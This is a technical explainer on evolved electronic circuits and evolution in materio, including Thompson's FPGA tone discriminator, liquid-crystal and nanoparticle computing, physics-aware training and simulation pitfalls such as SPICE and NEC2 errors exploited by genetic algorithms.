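The evolved circuit used the external clock. The original tone circuit's timing had drifted with temperature, but an external clock doesn't depend on the chip's temperature. At 6 MHz, the clock ticks about 300 times during the high half of each cycle of the 10 kHz tone and about 3,000 times for the 1 kHz tone. A human designer could tell the tones apart with a nine-stage counter, since only the 1 kHz tone lasts long enough for the count to reach 512, but the evolved circuit may have used the clock differently.

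The team then simulated the design with PSPICE's digital simulator, and it behaved exactly like the real circuit. The original tone circuit had failed the same test. A digital simulation doesn't include stray coupling, leakage or other peculiarities of a particular chip, so a circuit that works in it doesn't need them. This is probably better evidence that the circuit will work on a new chip than another good score on the five test chips.

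The simulation also showed many transient signals, brief changes that a conventional designer would try to avoid or wait out. Thompson therefore suggested that evolution can find circuits that are digital, and gain robustness from it, but are outside the range of digital designs that people normally use.

He had hoped to make it easier for evolution to generalize than to specialize. This is plausible because, to specialize in five different chips at once, one string of configuration bits would have to exploit a different set of accidents on each chip. To generalize, evolution has to find only one mechanism that ignores the accidents, and an external clock makes such a mechanism easier to find. Adding chips to the test makes specializing harder but leaves the general solution about as hard to find as before.

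The experiment with the clock fits this hope well but doesn't confirm it, because it combined a clock with varied conditions. A run with a clock on one chip might also have produced a digital circuit. The 1998 experiment started from an unclocked population, and its partial success is weaker support. Gordon and Bentley give no scores from either experiment for chips that weren't used in the evolution. They suggest that something in the genetic algorithm and the chip's architecture favoured generalization. If so, another chip or algorithm might do worse.

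### What the tests leave out

Circuits evolved on a sample of the possible inputs don't always work on the rest. Gordon and Bentley contrast Thompson's result with experiments by Miller and Thomson, who tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. The program scored candidates on only some of the 64 possible input pairs, and no run produced a circuit that multiplied correctly in general. Drawing a new random set of pairs in every generation didn't help. With square roots, Miller and Thomson did get some acceptable circuits from incomplete tests, but only when the missing cases concerned the low-order bits, which contributed little to the score.

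Temperature and supply voltage are easier to sample than a multiplier's inputs. A circuit usually behaves much the same at 40 °C as at 39 °C, but testing a multiplier on one pair of inputs gives little evidence of whether it will be right for the next.

An evolved circuit that works on a few chips may still fail on others. Suppose a circuit fails on one chip in ten. The probability that it works on five randomly chosen chips is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure, an engineer would need to test it on 29 chips. This calculation applies only to chips that weren't used in the search, because selection has already favoured designs that work on the ones that were.

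Evolution can still exploit anything that stays the same in every test, however many chips are used, including how often a test instrument takes readings. According to *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), the evolved oscillators satisfied the fitness goal by aliasing a harmonic of the target frequency. Aliasing occurs when an instrument takes readings too seldom to follow a signal. If it takes 4,000 readings a second, a 5 kHz wave produces the same readings as a 1 kHz wave, because the faster wave completes exactly one extra cycle between readings.

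These oscillators were sensitive to temperature and to the individual chip. Testing on more chips might have reduced this sensitivity, but it would not have removed the aliasing, because the same instrument would have measured every chip. Changing the interval between readings would have revealed the aliasing immediately. The same caution applies to the radio signals, soldering iron and oscilloscope in Layzell's laboratory, since five boards in one room are all exposed to the same surroundings. Boards powered from one supply also receive the same supply noise.

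### Keeping the search within the design rules

The simplest remedy is to exclude the circuits that cause the problem by letting the bit string describe only clocked circuits or circuits without feedback. The manufacturer's guarantees then cover the evolved circuit as they would a human-designed one. The search needs no extra chips or temperature control, and it can run in simulation.

A rule can also be applied through the score, so circuits may break it during the search. Gordon and Bentley describe how researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba evolved a state machine, a circuit that steps through a fixed set of states. Only the fitness test favoured circuits of this type, and they appeared only near the end of the runs. Nobody knows whether the freedom to try other circuits first helped. Unlike a rule built into the string, a rule applied through the score doesn't guarantee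 that the final circuit will follow it.

The rules tend to increase the number of components because, as Gordon and Bentley note, a digital circuit tends to need more of them than an analogue circuit for the same computation. A strict rule also excludes the kind of design Thompson (1997) was looking for, one with "a greater respect for the natural properties of the implementation medium".

A search that can't use analogue effects can still find designs that people tend to miss. Miller and colleagues evolved adders and multipliers from ordinary logic gates in a purely digital simulation, and many of the results were unusual and used few gates. Some relied on multiplexers and XOR gates (an XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1), which the traditional algebraic methods don't handle well.

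Some groups go further and let the search connect only larger blocks with fixed functions, which shortens the string and leaves fewer designs to search. Thompson objected that larger blocks also make each change to a design more drastic. A search that depends on many small improvements may then find none, and at the extreme it is no better than trying designs at random. Someone also has to choose suitable blocks for each new kind of problem.

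### Adding noise and faults

An experimenter can instead add random noise to every simulated signal during testing. A circuit that depends on an exact voltage then fails some of the tests, so its average score drops below that of a circuit that tolerates the noise. Adding faults to the tests can likewise favor circuits that tolerate faults. Digital gates handle small voltage changes well, but a system made of them can fail completely if one gate's output sticks at 0 or 1.

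Messy gates are simulated gates that are noisy and may fail. Researchers have used them to evolve adders and multipliers, then tested the best circuits at other noise levels and failure rates. The searches could use signals between 0 and 1, and they found some novel and surprisingly efficient circuits. Because the experiments were simulated, they show only that a search can respond to noise and faults that a programmer has specified. Real noise may be quite different, for example because a drop in supply voltage disturbs many gates at once.

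Noise makes the scores less reliable, so each candidate needs more tests, which takes more time. If random failures shift a candidate's score by about 2 points from one test to the next, the program would have to test two candidates 32 times each to reduce the typical error in the difference between their scores to half a point. The winner may also come to depend on the noise, much as Layzell's inverter came to depend on the oscilloscope. Testing the winner with the noise switched off would reveal this.

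Thompson's *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* proposed making fault tolerance part of the task specification, whereas the conventional approach is redundancy, which means including spare parts. The program would test each candidate with faults deliberately present, so that the search would favour designs that tolerate them. The number of tests grows with the number of possible faults. A robot controller with 32 bits of memory, such as the sonar controller described earlier, has 32 ways for a single bit to be stuck at the wrong value, so a complete check takes 33 tests instead of one, with one test for each fault and one with no faults.

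Evolution may produce some fault tolerance without selecting for it directly. In one evolved robot controller, the memory held a table of what to do next, and each bit of the table was also a bit of the string that encoded the candidate design. A memory bit stuck at the wrong value therefore had the same effect as a mutation. Searches like this tend to settle on designs that most mutations don't harm, so the final controller should also tolerate most stuck bits. Gordon and Bentley report that it was quite robust to these faults. But Thompson couldn't show that evolution was responsible, because he had no easy way to produce comparable controllers by other means.

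This argument applies only to faults that resemble mutations. A stuck memory bit resembles one, but a warmer chip changes every delay at once, which no single mutation does. This is presumably why the tone circuit still made mistakes at 43 °C after thousands of generations of mutation.

### Evolving again on the device

If conditions change slowly or differ from one unit to the next, a circuit may not need to work everywhere, because the device can search for a new circuit whenever the old one stops working. In *Evolvable Hardware for Autonomous Systems*, Stoica (2005) defines "evolvable hardware" in the narrow sense as programmable hardware that configures itself this way, using a built-in evolutionary algorithm.

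Stoica's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applied the idea to extreme heat, using its programmable transistor arrays. In a simulated example described in Tech Briefs, the search evolved an AND gate to work at 27 °C, but the gate's response deteriorated as the temperature rose to 180 °C. A new search at 180 °C then found a circuit that came close to the desired behaviour. The article also mentions experiments on real arrays at controlled temperatures. Sekanina (2005) reports that evolution can also form computational elements at extremely low temperatures.

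The simulated AND gate is modest evidence, since a gate is a very small circuit and a transistor model may be inaccurate at 180 °C. It does illustrate the method's appeal well, because each search has to satisfy only one temperature. The drawback is that the device must also carry equipment to generate test signals, measure the output and run the genetic algorithm. This equipment must either withstand the heat that broke the original circuit or sit somewhere cooler.

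Differences between devices are easier to handle, because a factory can run the search once for each unit. Gordon and Bentley describe mobile phone filters whose analogue components varied from their specifications. A genetic algorithm tuned each filter to restore the required behaviour, so the manufacturer could use cheaper components and discard fewer chips.

Newer chips make this more attractive because their transistors are so small that atomic-scale irregularities affect performance. Bale, Campos and colleagues, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Runtime Variability Mapping and Mitigation*, present PAnDA, a chip on which software can change the effective width of the transistors after manufacture. The team placed ring oscillators across the chip and used their frequencies to map which areas were faster or slower. An engineer can use such a map to see where a correction is needed, whereas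 Thompson could find this out only by moving his circuit and seeing what went wrong.

*Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024) describes a design that combines re-evolution with strict digital rules. The design is a digital filter on an FPGA that turns raw pulses from a sensor into a standard shape. When the pulses change as the sensor's electronics age, a genetic algorithm adjusts the filter's parameters until its output matches its output for the original signal. This took less than a minute, and the improvement was larger when the signal had degraded more. The search changes only the settings of a conventional filter, so it cannot build a radio or an unclocked timer. However, the real data covered only one case of degradation, and the other tests used synthetic signals.

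The pulse shaper had a known target output to score each candidate against. A device in the field often has no such reference, or must interrupt its normal work to get one.

Sometimes a new search isn't necessary. Layzell found that when a fault disabled the best circuit in a population, another member often still worked, which he called populational fault tolerance. He traced it to remnants of an earlier, quite different design in some members' bit strings. Thompson had found something similar when he moved his tone circuit to a new region of the chip. A device that stores the whole final population can try the other members before starting a new search. Fifty strings of 1,800 bits take up about 11 kilobytes, and testing them all at five seconds each takes just over four minutes.

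However a replacement circuit arises, it goes into use after one short test under the conditions of that moment, without anyone having examined it. Gordon and Bentley cite Stoica's group as saying that, without a way to validate circuits that evolve in flight, critical spacecraft control systems can't realistically depend on them. The group therefore concentrated on sensors and sensor data processing, where a bad circuit does less harm.

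## Evolving computation in uncharacterized materials

The tone circuit and the evolved radio used physical effects that nobody had planned for. In evolution in materio, researchers look for such effects on purpose. They attach electrodes to a material that nobody has modelled and search for signals or voltages that make it compute. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes how some connections carry inputs and others carry outputs, while a genetic algorithm on an ordinary computer adjusts the remaining signals until the outputs are correct.

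### Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear

Gordon Pask built the first device of this kind decades before the FPGA, without a genetic algorithm. He put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a current-limited supply. Iron threads grew between the electrodes where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it drew more current and kept growing, while threads that carried no current dissolved.

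The dish had a simple form of memory. According to Bird and Di Paolo's *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, a network that had grown for a long time broke down slowly when the currents changed and grew back quickly when the original currents returned.

To train the dish, Pask monitored its electrical response and rewarded useful responses by raising the current limit, which allowed more growth without specifying its form. The threads were sensitive to vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetic fields, so any of these could become an input. Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer recalled a night in 1956 or 1957 when they hung a microphone over Baker Street in London and Pask said the dish was growing an ear.

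Pask later grew a network that responded to a 50 Hz tone and, with more training, could distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. Bird and colleagues report that the training took about half a day and that the public demonstration took place in 1958. Other networks detected magnetism or differences in acidity.

Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish, and his account omits how the sound got from the microphone to the threads. If it arrived as a voltage on an electrode, the microphone detected the sound and the threads only filtered its signal. The result would also have been hard to copy because it consisted of the threads themselves, so a second dish would have needed its own training.

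### Miller and Downing's proposal

Julian Miller and Keith Downing coined the term "evolution in materio" in a 2002 paper of the same name. They pointed out that engineers had perfected electronic components for conventional, top-down design, and that people who evolved circuits from them had been "abusing such components". They argued that evolution might work much better in a material with richer and more complicated physics, possibly at the molecular scale. Among other materials, they suggested liquid crystal, whose molecules realign when a voltage is applied.

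Complicated physics gives a search more effects to use, but it can also make the search harder, because a material that responds to many influences may not allow the small, repeatable improvements that Thompson's search relied on.

### A tone discriminator in a liquid-crystal display

Simon Harding and Miller tried the idea with an ordinary display. They removed the glass panel from its controller and laid it on a circuit board with 64 contact pads. Because the display had more than 200 connections, many pads touched several at once. Switches could connect each pad to any of eight lines or leave it unconnected. One line carried the tone, one led to the recording instrument and one was ground. The other five held steady voltages between −10 and +10 volts.

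Each candidate was a list of 64 connections and five voltages. The population had 40 members, and each copy received five mutations. Harding and Miller left out crossover because mixing two candidates could produce illegal wiring, such as two outputs. Each generation took about a minute. Runs stopped after 100 generations, or at most 4,000 tests.

The task was based on Thompson's. The output had to stay below 0.1 volts for a 100 Hz square wave and rise above 0.1 volts for a 5 kHz one, and the score was the percentage of readings on the correct side of that threshold. Some runs failed. In a successful one, the output was unsteady but mostly high for the 5 kHz wave and mostly low for the 100 Hz wave.

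In a short paper also titled *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman say that a tone discriminator was easier to evolve in liquid crystal than in an FPGA. Thompson's FPGA run took 250,000 tests, but his task was harder. His tones differed by a factor of 10, compared with 50 in the liquid-crystal task, and he wanted a steady output of 0 or 5 volts. In the liquid-crystal task, an output stuck at any voltage scores 50%. A single resistor and capacitor that smooth the signal could score nearly 75%, because their output would stay above 0.1 volts throughout the fast tone and drop below it for almost half of the slow one.

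Harding and Miller also evolved a controller that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. This task required twice as many inputs and outputs. Their liquid-crystal logic gates were slow and sometimes stopped working. Harding and Miller concluded that the material was unsuitable for ordinary logic.

The tone discriminators had a more serious problem. A working configuration failed when the team reloaded it, though the behaviour returned if the population evolved for another two or three generations. The longer account of the experiment, *Evolution in Materio*, attributes the failure to some instability in the system but does not specify whether it was in the liquid crystal.

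The display's response may have depended on the voltages it had received earlier. Harding and Miller's candidates applied steady voltages, which pull ions in the fluid towards the electrodes. Manufacturers drive displays with alternating voltages to avoid this. If earlier voltages did affect the response, each score would have depended partly on the candidates tested just before, and a few more generations would have recreated those conditions. Shuffling the test order or grounding every contact between tests would help to check this.

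### Control experiments for where the computing happens

Harding and colleagues assumed that the display acted as a network of resistors and capacitors. They thought the switches were unlikely to be responsible, since each has a capacitance of only about 20 picofarads. This is reasonable if the signal only passes through small resistances. A 20-picofarad capacitance charges in about 0.1 microseconds through one of the board's 4.7-kilohm protective resistors, while half a cycle of the fast tone lasts 100 microseconds. But charging it through a 10-megaohm instrument input, like that of Layzell's oscilloscope, would take about 200 microseconds, which is long enough to matter. The team acknowledged that it still had to prove that the liquid crystal was responsible.

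One way to test whether the task needs liquid crystal is to repeat the whole search without the display, and again with ordinary resistors and capacitors in its place. If these searches succeed as often as the original, the task doesn't need it. Removing the display from a finished circuit wouldn't show this, because the circuit might depend on the display only for an ordinary electrical property. Layzell's inverter stopped working without the oscilloscope, which had contributed only a resistance.

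Heating the liquid crystal would test whether the search relies on its special properties or on those of the glass and electrodes around it. Above a certain temperature, liquid crystal becomes an ordinary liquid and its molecules lose their common alignment. If the search still succeeded above that temperature, it would not be relying on the alignment.

### Carbon nanotubes in plastic

The European NASCENCE project ran from November 2012 to October 2015, according to the University of Twente's *NASCENCE* page. It worked with nanoparticles, carbon nanotubes and graphene films. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists the project's long-term goal as building devices from such materials without having to reproduce individual components.

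Kotsialos, Massey and colleagues, in *Logic Gate and Circuit Training on Randomly Dispersed Carbon Nanotubes*, used a thin solid film of nanotubes scattered at random through acrylic plastic. They evolved threshold logic, in which the output is 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds some value. Any network of resistors produces a weighted sum, so resistors could replace the film if the computer, rather than the film, applies the threshold.

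Mohid, Miller and colleagues (2014), in another *Evolution in Materio* paper, used a purpose-built interface board called Mecobo to search for the best values of 23 standard test functions. Some results came very close to the true optimum, or beat a well-known evolutionary program that ran entirely in software. The team considers these results promising, but a computer also ran the evolutionary algorithm in the material experiment, and that algorithm might have done well with almost anything between the electrodes. Repeating the search with plain resistors in place of the material would show how much the material contributed.

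Nichele, Farstad and Tufte, in *Universality of Evolved Cellular Automata in-Materio*, consider finding a suitable kind of computation for a material to perform one of the field's biggest problems. They chose elementary cellular automata, which repeatedly update a row of cells, each according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. They evolved the update rules in a mixture of nanotubes and polymer. Each rule is a truth table with only eight entries, so unless the material can also store the row of cells, other hardware has to store it and apply the rule repeatedly.

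### Logic gates from gold nanoparticles

Bose and colleagues at Twente used a random arrangement of up to 100 gold particles, each 20 nanometres across, between electrodes. Their paper, *Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic* (2015), reports that the same network could act as any two-input logic gate, depending on its control voltages. A conventional circuit would need about ten transistors to do this. If 100 such particles were packed into a square grid, the grid would be only about 210 nanometres on a side.

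The genetic algorithm adjusted six steady voltages. Phys.org's *Researchers use disordered matter for computation, evolving breakthrough nanoparticle Boolean logic network* (2015) reports that the algorithm almost always found a working gate within 200 generations. This took about an hour, largely because the test signals were slow. The experiment ran at about 0.3 kelvin, just above absolute zero.

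*A kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Boolean Logic Functionality* (Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer, 2023) explains the low temperature with a simulation that follows individual electrons. Insulating molecules separate the particles, and an electron can tunnel to the next particle only if the voltage difference is large enough to supply the energy needed to charge it. A junction therefore passes almost no current below a certain voltage. The charging energy is about 16 millielectronvolts, while thermal energy at 0.28 kelvin is only about 0.024 millielectronvolts. At room temperature, thermal energy is about 26 millielectronvolts, which is enough to carry electrons across even below that voltage, so the junctions behave much like ordinary resistors.

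This is important because resistors can't produce every gate. Mensing and colleagues score a gate by its output currents for the four input combinations:

$$F = \frac{m}{\sqrt{\text{MSE}} + \delta\,|c|}$$

Here *m* is the average current for the combinations that should give 1, minus the average for those that should give 0. MSE is the mean squared deviation of the currents from the average of their own group. The last term penalizes *c*, the average current for 0, and *δ* sets the size of the penalty. With *δ* = 0, the score for XOR becomes

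$$F_{\text{XOR}} = \frac{-2X}{\sqrt{M_l^2 + M_r^2}}, \qquad X = \tfrac14\,(I_{11} - I_{01} - I_{10} + I_{00}).$$

*I*₁₀ is the current when only the first input is on, and the other currents follow the same pattern. *M*ₗ and *M*ᵣ measure how much each input raises the current on average. *X* measures whether the effect of one input depends on the other.

The table compares two networks, with invented currents and *δ* = 0.

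| Network | *I*₀₀ | *I*₁₀ | *I*₀₁ | *I*₁₁ | AND | NAND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resistors | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 | −3.3 | 0 |
| Strongly nonlinear material | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 | −1.3 | 1.3 | 14 |

In a network of resistors, the effects of the two inputs add up, so *X* and the XOR score are zero at any control voltages. The wiring and contacts also normally respond in proportion to the voltage, so a good XOR gate is evidence that they are not the source of the computation. A saturating amplifier could still imitate the effect, which the experimenter can check by replacing the gold with resistors. Bose and colleagues' gates are much better evidence that a material computes than the liquid-crystal tone discriminator, whose task needed little more than a filter.

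*Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* calls the evolved gates stable and reproducible, which is a clear advance on the liquid crystal. But settings that work on one network may not work on another with a different arrangement of particles. Bose and colleagues say their method works around such differences, which it does by repeating the search on each device. At an hour per gate, tuning a million gates one after another would take 114 years. Faster signals and parallel tests would shorten this, but each gate would still need its own settings.

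The comparison with ten transistors also leaves out the refrigerator and the electronics that supply six voltages. Making the network larger may not help, since Mensing and colleagues found an optimal size in their simulations. Adding control electrodes did help, especially near the output, but each one adds a voltage to supply and tune.

### Dopant atoms in silicon

In *Classification with a disordered dopant-atom network in silicon*, Chen and colleagues (2020), also at Twente, replaced the gold with boron atoms implanted in silicon. Electric charge hops between the atoms, and the current again depends nonlinearly on the voltages. The team evolved all the two-input gates at up to room temperature, so this version needs no refrigerator. Wilfred van der Wiel, a member of both teams, cites the transfer to other materials in *Materializing Cognition* (2023) as evidence that the principle is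 general.

Chen and colleagues also evolved the device to pick out small features in images of handwritten digits, four pixels at a time. A linear classifier trained on the device's outputs was substantially more accurate than one trained on the original pixels. Both versions had the same kind of digital classifier and only one had the material, so this control shows that the device added something useful, but not that it did so better than a small digital circuit could.

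### Training on a model of the device

Evolution on a device requires a physical test for every candidate. Ruiz Euler and colleagues (2020) avoided this in *A deep-learning approach to realizing functionality in nanoelectronic devices*. They measured a dopant network at many combinations of voltages and trained a neural network to predict its output. This surrogate model is a formula, so a program can use gradients to adjust all the voltages at once, as in topology optimization. With the resulting settings, the real device behaved as the model had predicted.

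One set of measurements can now serve many tasks, and the search takes no time on the device. But a model again produces the score, so the search can exploit the model's errors, and the final test on the device is essential. The measurements also come from one sample during one period, so the model will need at least some new data if the device drifts or is replaced. Measuring every combination of voltages quickly becomes impractical. Seven voltages with ten levels each have ten million combinations, so the neural network has to predict the device's output for most of them.

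Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, keep the real system in the loop. In their physics-aware training, the physical system produces the output, and a digital model is used only to estimate which way to change the settings:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right|_{y\,=\,y_{\text{measured}}} \frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}$$

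*θ* is a setting, *y* is the output, *L* is the measure of error, *m* is the model's prediction and *η* is the step size. Suppose the output should be 1, the device produces 2*θ* + 0.3, and the model predicts 2*θ*. Training on the model alone gives *θ* = 0.5, at which the device produces 1.3. With physics-aware training, the program uses the measured output, which is 0.3 too high at this setting. The model correctly predicts that the output changes twice as fast as the setting, so the program lowers *θ* by 0.15 and the device produces 1. The model's constant error no longer matters, but a model that got the direction of the change wrong would still make the program adjust *θ* in the wrong direction.

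Wright and colleagues demonstrated the method on optical, mechanical and electrical systems. By contrast, *Optimization of a Hydrodynamic Computational Reservoir through Evolution* (2023) describes a search that used only a simulation to score ways of computing with ripples on shallow water. It leaves the comparison with real water to future work, so the size of the reality gap is unknown.

### Physical neural networks and ordinary chips

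Much recent work treats such devices as physical neural networks, in which a physical system performs some of the calculations of an ordinary neural network. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, ask whether this could lead to AI models 1,000 times larger than current ones, or to models that run privately on a phone. They are optimistic, but say that no method of training physical networks had yet matched the scale and performance of backpropagation, the gradient method used to train ordinary neural networks.

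Researchers have not settled on a replacement. *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026) adds another method to existing ones, which include gradient-free training and backpropagation through the physical device itself. Many of the systems it cites are optical.

When the gold gates appeared, the University of Twente's *Darwin on a Chip* described them as a proof of principle and predicted that the real benefit would come from scaling up. Ten years later, *Analogue speech recognition based on physical computing* (Zolfagharinejad et al., 2025) applied dopant devices to a much more practical task than a single logic gate. The devices extracted features from the sound at room temperature, and a separate analogue memory chip, which held most of the trained network, identified the words with nearly the accuracy of software. A fair comparison with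 an ordinary chip must include the energy and area of both parts and of the circuits that supply the control voltages, as well as the time needed to tune each new device.

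## Circuits and antennas evolved in simulation

Many searches for electronic circuits use no hardware until the end. Gordon and Bentley mention that both Koza's group and Lohn and Colombano evolved analogue circuits as netlists, the component lists that the SPICE simulator takes as input. Such a circuit can't use effects missing from the list, but it can depend on things that the simulator provides and a chip does not.

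A voltage source in SPICE, for example, is ideal unless the user adds a resistance to it, so it holds its voltage whatever current flows. A 5-volt source connected across a thousandth of an ohm supplies 5,000 amps, and the basic transistor models never burn out. If the fitness function measures only the output voltage, it doesn't penalize such currents, so the experimenter has to add a limit on current or power.

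### Gates that passed a simulated test

*Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, by Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes an evolved AND gate with a milder form of this problem. The search had connected the inputs to the drain and source terminals of transistors, the two ends of the current's path. Whatever drives such an input has to supply current, whereas a transistor's control terminal draws almost none. The simulated signal sources supplied the current easily, and the output had to drive only a fixed capacitor. When the team made the gate drive a copy of itself, its output voltage degraded.

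An evolved OR gate failed because the simulation had tested the inputs in an order that never required the output to fall. It had applied 00, 10, 01 and 11 in turn, for which an OR gate should output 0, 1, 1 and 1. When the team used a seven-step test that returned the inputs to 00 between the other combinations, the output fell very slowly.

A third gate, a NAND, worked when its inputs changed every few microseconds but gave wrong answers when they changed over seconds. Stoica and colleagues evolved several such circuits, which work only if the inputs switch before a stored charge drains away. Conversely, a search that tests only slow signals tends to produce slow gates.

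SPICE simulated all three gates correctly and showed each fault once the team ran the right test. The error *e(x)* came from the original test conditions, which left out requirements so obvious to an engineer that nobody had written them down. A search on a real chip under the same conditions could have produced the same faults.

The remedies cost much less than building chips. The team tested every input change that should alter the output, lengthened the simulation to 1.5 seconds to expose circuits that relied on stored charge, and allowed inputs to connect only to control terminals. Loading each candidate with a copy of itself would have served the same purpose as the restriction on inputs, but it takes longer, so the team did this only for the winner. The restriction made the search for gates that can drive one another almost ten times faster.

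With these changes, the search produced a gate that acts as a NAND or a NOR depending on whether its supply is at 1.8 or 3.3 volts. The team had it manufactured in a 0.5-micrometre process, and the measured behaviour corresponded well with the simulation. According to Stoica and colleagues, nobody had previously fabricated a circuit whose layout of connections came from evolution, as opposed to loading one onto a programmable chip. One small gate is limited evidence. It is also an easy case for the simulator, because the search ran at 1 kilohertz, far below the speeds at which the fine details of a transistor model matter. (The finished gate did work at 1 megahertz with a light load.)

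### Scoring partly in simulation and partly on the chip

If a programmable chip is available, the search can use it and the simulator together. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) named this approach in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, blending "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". They used one cell of a programmable transistor array, and the task was again an AND gate. Each run had 30 candidates and lasted 30 generations.

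They first ran the search about 20 times in simulation alone. Of the two best circuits they examined, the lower-scoring one worked on the chip and the higher-scoring one did not. The fitness function rewarded a high voltage for logical 1, and as the failed circuit's score in SPICE rose, the score became a worse predictor of how the circuit would behave on the chip. Conversely, a circuit evolved only on the chip gave a bad response in SPICE.

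The mixed search came in two forms:

- In combined evolution, the program tests every candidate in both places and averages the two scores.
- In complementary evolution, it tests each candidate in only one place, chosen at random, and chooses again in the next generation. Stoica and colleagues gave the chip and the simulator equal chances.

The random choice between simulation and chip works because a design has to survive for many generations. A circuit that works only in simulation is eliminated the first time the program tests it on the chip, so its chance of lasting five generations is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. A design that works in both places doesn't face this risk, and each candidate still needs only one test per generation.

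Stoica and colleagues ran each form five times. In every experiment, the six best circuits of the last generation behaved similarly in SPICE and on the chip. This clearly improved on the unmixed runs, though the task was very small.

Like the mean score over several chips, the simple average can favour a specialist, in this case a circuit that does very well in simulation but badly on the chip. Neither form of mixed search helps with errors that the chip and the simulator share. For example, an OR gate whose output never has to fall during the test would pass both in simulation and on the chip.

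The paper lists several reasons why simulation and hardware disagree. Some are familiar, such as simplified transistor models and instruments that load the circuit. Another is that a transistor's control terminal can be left unconnected, in which case it keeps the charge left by the previous candidate. Stoica and colleagues saw such circuits perform well when candidates were tested in rapid succession and worse when tested alone. SPICE can't predict their behaviour because the starting charge is unknown.

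They also tried rewarding disagreement between the chip and the simulator, for example by dividing the chip score by the simulator score. Preliminary runs produced circuits that worked on the chip and failed in SPICE. This might be a good way to search deliberately for unmodelled physics, but a low simulator score easily inflates the ratio. A circuit that scores 50 on the chip and 1 in simulation gets 50, while one that scores 100 on the chip and 10 in simulation gets 10.

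### Randomizing what the simulator gets wrong

Mixtrinsic evolution requires hardware that can be quickly reconfigured to implement any candidate design. Nick Jakobi, who evolved robot controllers at Sussex in the 1990s, found a method that requires only a simulator, as long as the experimenter knows roughly where the simulator is inaccurate.

The experimenter first decides which real-world features the solution should use. The simulator models these features, with a little random variation because the model is never exact. It also needs other features to run, and many of them will be false. The program gives these other features new random values in every trial, over such a wide range that no candidate can gain by relying on them. Jakobi called this a minimal simulation because only the chosen features have to be accurate.

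As an invented example, suppose nobody knows the stray capacitance at some point on a chip, and the engineer has entered 5 picofarads in the simulator. One candidate circuit uses that capacitance for timing and works only if it is between 4 and 6 picofarads, while another does not depend on it.

| Candidate | Score at 5 pF | Average score, 0 to 20 pF at random |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the capacitance as a timer | 100 | 10 |
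| Ignores the capacitance | 85 | 85 |

The search keeps the timer when the simulation uses a fixed capacitance, but keeps the other circuit when the capacitance is randomized. The engineer can do this without learning the true capacitance.

The amount of variation in the simulation matters. In earlier work with Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey, Jakobi found that robot controllers transferred best to real robots when the simulated sensors were about as noisy as the real ones.

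An experimenter can't randomize something that isn't in the simulator or that nobody suspects. The method would not have helped with Layzell's oscilloscope unless somebody had thought of adding an unknown resistance at the output. It also gives up any benefit the randomized effect might have provided. If the capacitance really is 5 picofarads on every chip, the engineer loses a better circuit that relied on that value.

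### How a program simulates a wire antenna

Antennas suit simulation because the physics is simple and thoroughly tested, at least for thin wires. Linden scored every candidate in *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms* (1997) with the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, version 2 (NEC2), a free program that antenna engineers had used since the early 1980s.

NEC2 divides each wire into short straight segments and looks for the current in every one. A current in one segment produces an electric field at all the others. On a perfect conductor, the field along the wire has to be zero everywhere except at the feed point, where the transmitter applies a voltage. This gives one equation per segment,

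$$Z I = V,$$

where *I* lists the unknown currents, *V* the applied voltages (zero at all but the feed), and *Z* the effect of each segment on each other one. Once the program has the currents, it adds up their contributions in every direction to get the radiation pattern. The voltage at the feed divided by the current there is the antenna's impedance.

In 1997, simulating an antenna with fewer than 100 segments took under 20 seconds, and the time grew with the square of the number of segments. Each of Linden's searches needed a few thousand simulations.

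The equations are only as good as the assumption that each segment is a thin filament with a smoothly varying current. Linden collected the resulting rules from the literature:

| What to check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Longest segment | A tenth of a wavelength, or a fifth where the current is weak and smooth |
| Shortest segment | Possible trouble below 1/250 of a wavelength, and a hard limit near 1/1,000 |
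| Segment length divided by wire radius | Above 2 for 1% accuracy, above 0.5 for a reasonable result |
| Wire thickness | Circumference much smaller than the wavelength |
| Close parallel wires | Identical division into segments |
| Connections | Only where the ends of segments meet |

One of Linden's antennas, for 1,600 megahertz, had a wire about 6 centimetres long and 1 millimetre in radius, divided into five segments. Each segment was 12 millimetres long, less than a tenth of the 19-centimetre wavelength. Using 60 segments to improve accuracy would make the result worse, because each segment would be only as long as the wire's radius.

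The rule about connections causes the most trouble in a search. If two wires cross in the middle of their segments, NEC2 doesn't join them, although a builder would have to join them or bend one around the other. The point at which NEC2 evaluates one segment's field may also lie inside the other segment, which can cause large errors.

### Wires that cross

Linden warned that a genetic algorithm can easily break a simulator's assumptions and produce designs that "simulate well but are not physically feasible". In one of his own later experiments, the search could connect any of eight points in a plane with wires. When wires crossed, NEC2 sometimes reported no gain at all and sometimes reported falsely high gain. Linden therefore had the program leave out any wire that would cross an earlier one.

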